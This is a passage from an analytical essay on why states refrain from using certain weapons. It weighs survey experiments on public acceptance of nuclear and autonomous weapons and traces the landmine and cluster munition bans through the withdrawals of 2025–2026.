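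The accounts also make different predictions about what happens after a major power breaks the rule. Other states would follow if the rule was a tradition and hold back if it was a taboo, while the utility account predicts that they would copy whatever worked. These predictions are hard to test on autonomous weapons because there may be no rule to break. GIGA reports that such weapons already operate in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, and that no binding international law governs them. If a great power used them openly and others followed, a defender of the stigma account could reasonably say that no stigma had yet formed.

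The remaining disagreement is whether people can stigmatise a use of AI when they can't stigmatise AI itself. The example of chlorine suggests that they can, since releasing it into a trench is a crime even though hardly anyone minds waterworks disinfecting drinking water with it. However, Allison and colleagues expect the use of tear gas in war to cause little public aversion, because governments can generally use it legally against civilians.

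Vaynman and Volpe reach a similar idea without relying on morality. They suggest that states manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities, though they accept that states could then respond only after the damage was done. On the tradition account, rivals must also be able to see the behaviour. A utility theorist would consider the question secondary, since states will give up the uses they can do without and keep the rest.

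Current policy distinguishes AI as a technology from particular uses of it. According to SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025), no dedicated framework governs AI in nuclear forces, and existing initiatives mostly aim to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports an expert recommendation to bar AI from ever authorising a nuclear strike, as well as a January 2026 Pentagon memo that calls for removing bureaucratic barriers to military AI. A government could in principle follow both the recommendation and the memo.

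### The nuclear analogy and its critics

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works fall into four areas: the early control of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None of these areas is about why states leave weapons unused, so the debate among the stigma, utility and tradition accounts seems to have had little influence on this literature.

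Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue for nuclear arms control as the main model, on the grounds that the dangers are comparable and that hostile superpowers reached agreements they could verify. They add that AI researchers already know the basic ideas, but this is a better reason to use the analogy for teaching than to believe it.

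Fujimoto and Benz cite a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons it emitted. No instrument does the same for AI. Fujimoto and Benz concede that private companies lead AI development, that AI is digital, and that it changes faster than diplomats negotiate. They accept that the time for AI arms control may not have come, and recommend measures to build confidence between states as another tool.

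Other critics in Hatz's review object that AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment. Some add that there is no consensus on AI's risks like the one after Hiroshima, but this overstates the contrast, because the nuclear stigma took years to develop. The Guardian, quoted in ForcesWatch's *The AI arms race*, suggests that historians may compare the use of AI in attacks on Iran with the atomic bombings of Japan. Even if the comparison is fair, it gives no reason to expect immediate revulsion.

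Hatz replies to the critics that even a loose analogy can provide vocabulary and warnings about failed policies, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but a prediction requires a closer resemblance than a warning does. The nuclear analogy seems good for launch authority, where the temptation is rare and the possible disaster is nuclear, but poor for targeting software.

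The nuclear analogy is also misleading about arms races, because the superpowers left the nuclear weapons they built during the Cold War unused, while an army that builds cheap drones in the middle of a war means to use them within weeks. A Ukrainian drone pilot interviewed in 2023 makes this analogy in AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, likening the race for autonomous systems to the Cold War nuclear race.

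Rapid use need not rule out later restraint. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* summarises a September 2025 book by Matthijs Maas, who found no substantive binding rules in any country that leads in autonomous weapons. Maas cautions against treating autonomous warfare as inevitable, because regulation could follow deployment or a stigma that deployment provokes. The Geneva Protocol, for example, followed World War I, in which armies had used gas on a huge scale.

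## What survey experiments show about public willingness

Archives can show that an official refused to use a weapon, but rarely whether he would have agreed if it had worked better. Survey experiments get closer to an answer by giving randomly chosen groups of people different versions of the same scenario. The groups are alike on average, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from what the researchers changed. If support rises when the scenario makes a weapon more reliable, some of the opposition must have rested on doubts about its performance. If support barely changes, the opposition looks more like stigma.

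Although most survey respondents are ordinary citizens, who don't order strikes, their answers matter to the stigma account. In Tannenwald's theory, a taboo can restrain a leader who has no moral objection to using a weapon if voters do object.

### A terrorist laboratory in Syria

In January 2011 the political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria. Respondents had to choose whether the United States should destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles. The nuclear strike always had a 90 percent chance of success. The conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance, depending on the version, and about 150 people read each version. Expected civilian deaths were the same for both strikes.

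*Atomic Aversion* (2013) became the starting point for most later work on public willingness to use nuclear weapons. In its experiment, 19 percent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike to a conventional one when both were equally likely to work. This rose to 39 percent when the conventional strike's chance of success fell to 70 percent, and to 51 percent when it fell to 45 percent. Given the size of the groups, each figure could be off by about eight points, but the rise is too large to be sampling error.

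The 19 percent support in the first version is good evidence of an aversion to nuclear weapons, because people who saw no difference between the weapons would have split about evenly. But if the taboo were strict, support should also have stayed low in the other two versions, and it rose. About half the respondents still refused the nuclear strike when the alternative would probably fail to stop a terrorist bomb. Roughly a third seem to have been averse to nuclear weapons but willing to use them for a large enough advantage.

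As Allison and colleagues summarise the results, people rejected the nuclear strike mainly because they feared it would set a precedent that would lead to nuclear strikes on the United States. This practical concern supports the tradition account more than the taboo account, although people may find a practical reason easier to give than a moral one, as officials in Washington apparently did.

Respondents were also more willing to approve of a nuclear strike the president had already ordered than to choose one themselves. A leader who looked only at what the public wanted beforehand would therefore overestimate the backlash.

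### Iranian civilians and American soldiers

A 2017 study by Sagan and Valentino posed a much harder moral choice. In their scenario, Iran attacks an American ship, and the United States invades but stalls. It can push on to Tehran, which is expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. About 56 percent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. When the toll was 2 million, about 48 percent still preferred the strike, and a majority said they would approve if it went ahead.

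Another group read that conventional bombing would also kill 100,000 civilians, and about 67 percent preferred that to the ground war. The 11-point gap is a fair estimate of how much the word "nuclear" reduced support in this scenario. It suggests that some stigma exists but that concern for American soldiers easily outweighed it. Respondents who chose conventional bombing also accepted the deliberate killing of civilians, so the experiment is at least as much evidence that the norm against such killing is weak as it is evidence about nuclear weapons.

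The result depends on the choices offered, and nobody in these groups could choose a negotiated peace. Charli Carpenter and two colleagues went further in 2021, arguing that such experiments can prime Americans to accept war crimes. Presenting an atrocity as one of two official options implies that reasonable people are considering it. But real advisers can present atrocities the same way, as with the American plan of May 1953 to use mustard gas and atomic weapons against Chinese troops.

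### Arguments that survive a reply

In most experiments, respondents read only one side of an argument, but in a real crisis they would hear both. Sagan and Valentino therefore paired arguments for and against nuclear use in a 2025 study, described in *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University that Sagan co-directs. Counter-arguments largely cancelled the effect of most messages. The exception was a warning that American nuclear use might encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which significantly reduced support for nuclear use even after respondents had read the other side. Moral and legal arguments had much smaller effects.

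This result supports Paul's and Schelling's account of restraint less clearly than it seems to. Sagan and Valentino think a message changes minds if it is new to the respondent, seems relevant and withstands rebuttal. Nearly everyone already knows the moral case against nuclear weapons, and most of the people it persuades will have opposed nuclear use before the experiment began, so reading it again can't move them much. Fewer people have thought about precedent. The experiment therefore shows which argument can add to existing opposition, but not how much of that opposition was moral in the first place.

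To reduce public support for using a weapon, describing what enemies might do with it next will probably work better than repeating that its use is wrong.

### Holding casualties and effectiveness constant

The Syrian experiment compared only two kinds of weapon. In January 2023, Allison and colleagues surveyed 1,046 Americans using a conjoint design, which varies several features of a choice at once so that researchers can separate the effect of each. In the scenario, Japan is in a conflict with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and the United States is considering an attack on a factory that arms the enemy's warships.

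Each respondent judged ten pairs of possible strikes. Each strike used cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had a 65 or 95 percent chance of destroying the target factory and would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount" of people. Respondents rated their approval of each strike from 1 to 5, then chose one from each pair.

Allison and colleagues found that replacing a conventional weapon with a nuclear one lowered approval by 0.91 points when the other features were held constant. Biological weapons lowered it by 0.76, chemical weapons by 0.73 and cluster munitions by 0.24, while approval for cyber weapons was about the same as for conventional ones. Raising the chance of success from 65 to 95 percent increased approval by only 0.18 points. The gap between weapons of mass destruction and the rest was more than 0.5 standard deviations, which is usually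 considered at least a medium effect. The gap between nuclear weapons and the other two weapons of mass destruction was only 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations.

The paper ranks casualties as the strongest influence on support, ahead of weapon type. This matches what respondents said mattered to them, since 71 percent called casualties very important and 58 percent said the same of weapon type. But their approval ratings suggest a different order. Approval fell by 0.57 when deaths went from "some" to "a massive amount," clearly less than it fell with the switch to a nuclear weapon.

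A higher chance of success also raised approval less for stigmatised weapons. The increase was 0.27 points for a conventional strike, about 0.15 for a nuclear strike and less than 0.1 for a biological one. Under a strict taboo, success should have made no difference to approval of the stigmatised weapons, and if only usefulness mattered, it should have raised approval of every weapon equally. The responses fell between these two predictions, and were closer to giving success less weight for moral reasons than to refusing to consider it.

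When the nuclear strike was more likely to succeed than the non-nuclear one, 76 percent still chose the non-nuclear strike. Only 61 percent did in the closest version of the Syrian experiment, where the nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance of success and the non-nuclear strike had a 70 percent chance. Americans may have become more averse to nuclear weapons in the twelve years between the surveys, but the scenarios differ enough to explain the gap. Russia and China could fire back with nuclear weapons, which Al Qaeda did not have. A factory that supplies warships is also a less frightening target than a laboratory building a terrorist bomb.

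To test whether fear of retaliation explained how people ranked the weapons, the researchers asked them whether China would respond with a significant counterattack. About 87 percent expected one after a conventional strike and about 88 percent after a chemical one, so the expected chance of retaliation can't explain why people disliked chemical weapons more. But the researchers did not ask how severe the counterattack would be. A respondent could expect retaliation in every case and still think that only a nuclear strike would bring nuclear retaliation.

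These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people dislike certain weapons only because they work badly or kill too many people. They don't show whether the remaining aversion is moral. The categories of deaths were vague, so respondents may have imagined a higher number for "many" when the weapon was nuclear. They may also have considered precedent, which the design did not vary.

The evidence on chemical weapons is less consistent. A 2023 experiment by Smetana and colleagues found Americans more averse to chemical than to nuclear weapons, possibly because they associate gas with "rogue" states. Allison and colleagues, whose scenario involved no such state, found the opposite. They also cite a 2022 study in which many people who professed belief in the chemical taboo were insincere. Insincere support for a norm can still restrain a government that believes it is real, but the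 norm may break down quickly once violating it becomes attractive.

### Opposition to "killer robots" and a choice of drones

Early evidence on autonomous weapons came from polls that asked people whether they supported them. Carpenter found in 2013 that about 55 percent of Americans did not. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reported that 62 percent of respondents in a December 2020 poll across 28 countries were opposed and 21 percent were in favour. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, paid for that poll. Support varied widely between countries. In an earlier round, Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reported 50 percent support in India and 24 percent in the United States.

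Campaigners used such figures to argue that the weapons offend the "dictates of the public conscience", which an old clause in the laws of war makes the standard where no specific rule exists. In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz challenged this with an experiment in which opposition weakened substantially when autonomous weapons had a military advantage over the alternatives. Carpenter disputed his conclusion in Duck of Minerva's *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), pointing out that most of the military personnel in her survey had also been opposed. Horowitz answered in Duck of Minerva's *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that simply asking people whether they oppose autonomous weapons doesn't separate their views on autonomy from their views on weapons, since a pacifist would oppose a rifle too.

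Asking people to choose between two weapons removes most of that problem. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf and colleagues (2023) told 999 Americans about a planned strike on an insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could send a drone whose pilot picks the target or one whose software does. With no further information, only 7 percent preferred the autonomous drone. The odds of preferring it doubled when both drones had the same risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, which converts to a share of about 13 percent. They rose another tenfold, to a share of roughly 60 percent, when the autonomous drone's risk was slightly lower.

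The jump probably happened because people had assumed that machines make more mistakes. In a separate survey, respondents put the risk of misidentification at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. Some opposition did not depend on this assumption. People who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer a pilot, and making the autonomous drone much safer won hardly any more support than making it slightly safer. Telling people that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths made no significant difference, though legal scholars worry a great deal about accountability.

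That result might not hold outside the United States, and Americans might have accepted the autonomous drone only because its targets were terrorists. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested both possibilities in *Mind over Metal* (2026), with an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the information participants received about targeting risk and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, risk information affected opinion in similar ways in all four countries, and the identity of the enemy had no significant effect. Overall support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

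This makes it more likely that attitudes to autonomous weapons depend on how often people expect the weapons to hit civilians. It also weakens a common objection to the American experiments, since the support apparently did not come from using terrorists as the villains.

### Six military uses of AI in nine countries

Armies also use AI for purposes other than autonomous weapons, and people may judge those uses quite differently. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had the polling company Ipsos survey 1,000 people in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), with 4 as the midpoint. These are the average ratings in four of the countries.

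| Use of AI | UK | US | Germany | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.40 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.33 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 5.36 |
| Identifying targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 5.38 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 5.28 |
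| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 5.06 |

Fully autonomous killing received the lowest average rating in all nine countries, but that average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain. Software that recommends targets was rated much higher. This fits the stigma account's prediction that people would object specifically to machines that kill on their own and accept software that advises an officer. The differences between countries are less reliable than the rankings within each country, since people in some countries may give higher ratings to everything.

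The same respondents also rated how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The American average was 6.05 out of 7. Yet those Americans gave an average of 4.31 to a system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Some may have excused it because the question called it a defence system, or may have pictured it shooting at vehicles. Even so, many people seem to hold the principle less firmly when they judge a particular case. About 7 percent of the Americans could not say whether they agreed with the principle, while 22 percent could not rate the system.

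Jungherr and colleagues then examined who supports military AI. Belief that AI benefits society was by far the best predictor of support across the six uses. Its standardised coefficient was 0.63, so people one standard deviation more optimistic about AI gave ratings about 0.63 points higher on the seven-point scale. The coefficient for principled opposition to machines that kill was practically zero (−0.02). For the fully autonomous weapon alone it was −0.17, still a much smaller effect than that of optimism about AI. A moral objection to killer robots therefore exists, but it hardly extends to other military uses.

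Two results surprised the researchers. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more in favour of its military use, and so were people with more confidence in international rules. Perhaps people who think AI is dangerous don't want only their rivals to have it. Or some respondents may give high ratings to almost any statement, which would make answers to unrelated questions correlate and hide part of the effect of principled opposition. The survey didn't use randomised scenarios, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

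### When other countries build the weapon

The tradition and utility accounts both predict that people will drop their objections when rivals acquire a weapon. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 percent were opposed. Support rose to 53 percent when respondents assumed that another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Strong support rose from 12 to 25 percent.

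DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, found much the same in an experiment with 2,500 Americans. Reading that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons made respondents more supportive. DiGiuseppe and colleagues interpret this as security concerns overriding opposition to a taboo weapon. But support also rose when the countries were allies, who pose little threat. Some respondents may have inferred that a weapon can't be so bad if friendly democracies are building it, which could weaken a stigma even when no one feels threatened.

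Competition did not reduce support for global cooperation to limit AI in war. Respondents seem to have wanted both an agreement and weapons for their own country if others had them. These preferences are consistent, and governments that campaign for arms control while arming themselves share them.

### Nuclear and autonomous weapons compared

At first sight, information changes opinion on autonomous weapons much more than opinion on nuclear ones. Preference for the nuclear strike in Syria rose by 32 points, but only when the conventional strike was half as likely to work. Preference for the autonomous drone rose by nearly 50 points after a modest improvement in its accuracy. More respondents were initially averse to autonomous weapons than to nuclear ones, 93 percent against 81, but their aversion seemed easier to overcome.

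The Syria experiment, however, made the nuclear strike better at destroying a target, while the Nigeria experiment made the autonomous drone less likely to kill civilians. The large shift toward the drone is evidence against a strict taboo on killing by machine. But it does not show that people care only about military usefulness, because someone can switch to the safer drone for entirely moral reasons.

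The results from Allison and colleagues allow a fairer, if rough, test of whether people accept a nuclear weapon when it kills fewer people. Their regression predicts approval of about 1.8 out of 5 for a nuclear strike that kills "some" people, and about 2.2 for a conventional strike that has the same chance of success but kills "a massive amount." Most respondents came to support the autonomous drone when it meant fewer deaths, but even a large difference in deaths did not make the nuclear strike more acceptable than the conventional one. This is probably the best evidence in the survey literature that nuclear weapons carry a stigma of their own and that autonomous weapons, so far, carry only a weak one.

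It is less clear that the difference will last. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that the stability of people's attitudes to autonomous weapons depends on the strength of their moral conviction and on whether they object to what the weapon is or to what it does. Objections to error rates should fade as the software improves, but objections to a machine deciding whom to kill may not. Campaigners could try to persuade people who object to the errors to object to the machine's role as well. The nuclear stigma took about ten years to reach most Americans, so researchers running a survey experiment in 1946 might well have concluded that no such stigma was possible.

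### From respondents to people who decide

Respondents in these experiments learn the odds of success as a fact. In a war nobody knows those odds, and the estimates usually come from people who want to use the weapon. If a government announced that its autonomous drones misidentified fewer civilians than its pilots did, critics would dispute the figure, and many people might fall back on their assumption that machines make more mistakes. The shift in opinion measured in the experiments is therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect of good performance. Anger or fear after an actual attack, which a questionnaire can't reproduce, could push opinion further.

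Most of the experiments also used American samples. Americans live in a country that has used nuclear weapons and is unlikely to be invaded, which may make them unusually accepting of both kinds of weapon. The newer studies partly address this, since they found that the effect of risk information held in four very different countries. But the nine-country survey did not cover Ukraine, Russia, Israel or India, where experience of war or strong support for military technology might matter most.

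Allison and colleagues cite some evidence that public opinion influences decision-makers. British politicians who saw polling data changed their views on international issues, and public resistance made military officers warier of recommending force. In another study, public preferences affected policymakers' willingness to support nuclear use. Experiments on decision-makers are rarer. One described in War on the Rocks asked members of the British parliament, as well as the public, about computers that could launch nuclear weapons. But legislators don't command armies, and the officers and ministers who do are seldom surveyed. Leaders' views can also differ widely from the public's. In the 1950s, Eisenhower and Dulles felt bound by an aversion to nuclear weapons that they did not share.

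Even if voters disliked autonomous weapons just as much, they would have more trouble restraining a government's use of them, because a government that expects disapproval can decline to say whether a drone had a pilot.

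## Mines and cluster munitions: bans on weapons whose value is disputed

Anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions provide evidence of how real governments behave, whereas survey experiments rely on imagined wars. More than a hundred states gave up each weapon by treaty, and a few of them later decided they might need it.

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that goes off when somebody, whether a soldier or a farmer, steps on it or catches a tripwire. It can stay dangerous for decades. Members of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty may not use, make, store or transfer these mines, though they may keep the larger ones that stop tanks. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters many smaller bombs over a wide area. Some of these fail to explode on landing and lie on the ground much like mines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the weapon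 on similar terms.

Soldiers disagree about how useful mines are, so mines should be fairly easy to give up. If states abandon a mine ban when they feel they need mines, they are less likely to keep a ban on a weapon that armies clearly value, such as a drone that keeps working when jammed.

### How campaigners gave mines a bad name

When mines first appeared in the nineteenth century, people called them barbarous and cowardly, but armies gradually accepted them. By the 1990s they were weapons "of no particular ill repute", as Richard Price put it in a 1998 article on the landmine campaign. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, draw on Price's article and later research to explain how campaigners changed that.

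Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and more than a thousand eventually joined. Field hospitals supplied figures on how many people the mines were injuring and where, which nobody had known before. Photographs of people who had lost limbs made the figures harder to ignore. The campaign also published lists of governments, shaming those opposed to a ban and praising those in favour. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which usually prefers quiet diplomacy, ran public advertising for the first time. *The Banning of Anti-personnel Landmines* puts the advertising's potential audience at over 700 million people.

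Price also describes grafting, his term for attaching a new cause to a prohibition people already accept. Campaigners compared mines to weapons of mass destruction, because both threaten large numbers of people, kill indiscriminately and tend to escape the user's control. Anyone who accepted the comparison had a reason to want an absolute ban. The campaign was not always scrupulous, since it presented civilians as the most likely victims despite data to the contrary.

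Evidence of harm wasn't enough to get mines banned, because governments replied that their armies needed them. When members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) reviewed its rules on mines in 1995 and 1996, most resisted strict limits, usually because their defence ministries insisted. Campaigners therefore also had to argue that mines had little military use.

### The Red Cross study of 1996

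The ICRC commissioned Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the UN on mine clearance, to study the military value of anti-personnel mines. *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996) covered 26 conflicts since 1940, using only public sources. Blagden found no conflict in which the mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. He concluded that they had marginal tactical value at best, and only under demanding conditions.

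His reasons were mostly practical. Border minefields worked only if soldiers watched them constantly and could shoot at anyone who tried to cross, and even then the minefields had not prevented infiltration. Infantry had advanced through mined ground and accepted the casualties. Armies said they needed anti-personnel mines to protect their anti-tank mines, but there were few historical examples of this working. An army that laid mines also lost some of its own soldiers to them and found it harder to manoeuvre.

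The mines could be valuable to irregular forces that wanted to harass people indiscriminately, and they had been "all too effective" for controlling populations. Gas, too, has kept its value mainly against civilians.

Eight officers from eight countries, including Blagden, met in Geneva in February 1996 and unanimously concluded that the humanitarian consequences of anti-personnel mines far outweighed their limited military utility. By August 1997, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed the conclusions, including the general who had commanded British forces in the Gulf War. Ten officers from countries including the United States and Ukraine reviewed the study in 2004. According to the ICRC's *Anti-personnel landmines, Friend or Foe?*, they reaffirmed it and added that no circumstances could justify using the mines.

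A different group of military experts, convened by the ICRC in January 1994, had been equally unanimous in the opposite view, that mines were a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative. They blamed irregular forces for the humanitarian crisis. The two groups may have differed because the 1994 experts represented their countries, while the officers who endorsed the study did so in a personal capacity. The ICRC had also declared its support for a total ban in February 1994, before it commissioned the study. None of the 55 officers came from the United States, Russia or China, or from any of the five countries that have since left the treaty.

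The study also set a high standard, since hardly any small weapon decides a war and a weapon can be worth having without doing so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Landmines*, armies have used mines to channel an enemy into ground covered by their own guns. If that works, the guns cause the casualties and the mines' contribution is hardly recorded. Blagden acknowledges that public histories contain little about anti-personnel mines, so his failure to find a decisive case is weaker evidence that the mines lack value.

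Asian military analysts who met in Manila in July 1997 adopted much of the Geneva text but softened it. The Geneva group had said that border minefields "have not proved successful" against infiltration, while the Manila group said they had "not always" been successful. Several Manila participants thought that India and Pakistan had managed to mark, map and remove the mines they laid in their wars.

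The study makes a good case that armies had overrated mines, but a weaker case that no army in any situation would be better off with them. Supporters of a total ban need either to establish that stronger claim or to argue that the harm mines cause outweighs even a real military advantage. The ICRC relied mainly on the second argument, which left governments free to weigh the harm against the advantage again later.

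### Negotiating without the great powers

The CCW review produced only modest technical restrictions on mines. Canada then led a separate negotiation for states that already wanted a ban. Decisions required a two-thirds majority, and states that did not support a ban could attend only as observers. China, India and Russia stayed away, while the United States took part and tried to weaken the text. The process took 14 months, and states signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997.

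Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, argue that the ban met fairly weak opposition partly because the major armies no longer considered mines necessary. By the 1990s newer technology could protect borders and slow troops better than mines could, with the possible exception of the Korean peninsula. This is close to Royse's old rule that law restricts the weapons armies can do without. Low military value can't be the whole explanation, since so many defence ministries had fought to keep their mines a year or two earlier. But the states that valued mines most could stay out of the treaty, so its first members were the states least likely to miss them.

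Campaigners against cluster munitions called them "de facto landmines", linking their cause to the recent success of the campaign against landmines. Laos shows why the comparison was plausible. Between 1964 and 1973, aircraft dropped around 270 million submunitions on the country, and roughly 30 percent failed to explode, according to Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026). That left an estimated 80 million in the ground. The national clearance agency has disposed of just over 2 million items of ordnance of all kinds since it was founded in 1996.

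The harm cluster munitions cause and their military drawback are partly the same. A submunition that fails to explode does nothing to the enemy and may later injure the user's own troops when they advance. But this is an argument for more reliable submunitions as well as for a ban. Supporters of a ban again negotiated outside the CCW and adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008.

### Restraint by states that never joined

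If the stigma spread beyond the treaties' members, states that never signed should also have changed their behaviour. Rosert and Sauer report that the mine treaty almost completely halted the use, production and trade of anti-personnel mines, and that its "social power" led even non-members to comply.

The United States, the most important example, never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, saying that it still needed mines in Korea. Yet until 2024 it refrained from transferring the banned mines, and it made no new ones. It used them only in one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). It also paid for more mine clearance than any other country. No treaty required any of this, so stigma probably had some effect.

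The United States may also have had little use for mines in those years. In Iraq and Afghanistan its own soldiers had to patrol roads and villages, where mines would have endangered them. It quickly relaxed its restraint when a partner, Ukraine, had to hold a long front against Russia. In November and December 2024 President Biden's administration announced that it would send Ukraine anti-personnel mines as a "limited exception" to its policy. Officials had made similar exceptions for herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam.

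Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded Biden's restrictive 2022 policy in a memo of 2 December 2025. American forces may now use mines anywhere in the world, and senior commanders may decide when to lay "non-persistent" ones, which are supposed to become harmless after a time. According to the 1996 study, such designs were unlikely to reduce civilian casualties much, because the mechanisms might fail and armies might keep laying new mines in the same places. Policy would not have changed so much from one president to the next if American leaders had made the stigma against mines part of their country's identity.

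The evidence on cluster munitions is similarly mixed. In December 2025, 138 states voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the convention, including 25 that had not joined it, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). Only Russia and the United States voted against it, the United States for the first time. A vote commits a state to little, so production is better evidence. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States.

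According to the campaigners' annual survey, as summarised by Mines Action Canada (2026), 18 countries still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to, and all of them are outside the convention. The survey found new production in nine of them. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, which are also outside the convention, used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

By contrast, the survey has confirmed no use, production or transfer by any members since they joined, although investigators have yet to establish who used cluster munitions in Mali, a member, in May 2026. Forty-two members have also destroyed their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. A government that destroyed its stocks out of conviction would have to rebuild them if it changed its mind, so the ban can slow a return to the weapon.

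### The withdrawals

Lithuania was the first country to leave either treaty. Its withdrawal from the cluster munitions convention took effect on 6 March 2025, and 47 countries formally condemned it, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*.

The same month, ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended that their countries leave the mine treaty. Latvia's parliament was the first to vote to leave, in April, and Finland's prime minister also recommended withdrawal. All five governments cited the military threat from Russia. Counter-IED Report's *Campaigners sound alarm as European nations move to exit landmine ban* reports that rights groups fear a slippery slope. In June campaigners presented an appeal from 101 Nobel laureates, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*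 (2025).

The appeal did not stop the withdrawals. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), the three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so the Baltic states left in December 2025 and the other two early in 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again.

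Ukraine's position is different because it is already at war. It announced its withdrawal on 29 June 2025, and military analysts said mines could help slow Russian advances, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025). But the treaty doesn't let a member leave during an armed conflict. In July Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty doesn't allow either.

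Ukraine had probably broken the treaty before then. UN News (2025) reported signs that it had used mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently laid by drones, though the scale was unclear. The 1996 study had warned that armies would scatter large numbers of mines from a distance and find it almost impossible to map them.

The other members responded mildly. At their meeting in Geneva in December 2025, some delegations acknowledged the departing states' security concerns, while others denied that any military use could justify the harm. In the final report, the members expressed "regret" over the withdrawals and rejected Ukraine's suspension. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording was too weak.

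Members of the cluster munitions convention have also been lenient about weapons bound for Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions at least seven times between July 2023 and October 2024, and some shipments apparently crossed Germany, according to Particle News' *New monitor report finds over 1200 civilian casualties from cluster munitions*. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to move almost 50,000 American-made munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine through private firms, including Bulgarian ones. Germany and Bulgaria both belong to the convention. Neither the United States nor Ukraine does, so neither broke a promise through the American transfers. But Ukraine had promised not to keep or use anti-personnel mines.

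### Casualties and membership in late 2026

*Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (ABC News, 2026) reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years. About 84 percent were civilians. The withdrawals did not cause the rise. Myanmar had 1,891 of the casualties, and both sides in its civil war use mines. Syria had 1,602, as people returned to contaminated towns and farmland.

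Recorded casualties from cluster munitions rose from 314 in 2024 to at least 1,063 in 2025, including 927 in Ukraine. Attacks caused 946 of the 2025 casualties, all in Ukraine and Myanmar, and older remnants caused the other 117. Some of the increase may reflect better counting, since around 40 attacks in 2024 had no published casualty figures.

Total membership has changed little despite the withdrawals. The mine treaty had 166 members before the five withdrew and has 162 now, because Lebanon joined after they gave notice. The cluster munitions convention has 112, the same number as before Lithuania left, because Vanuatu joined in September 2025. But Lithuania's departure matters more than Vanuatu's joining, because Lithuania thinks it might have to fight a land war and Vanuatu was never likely to.

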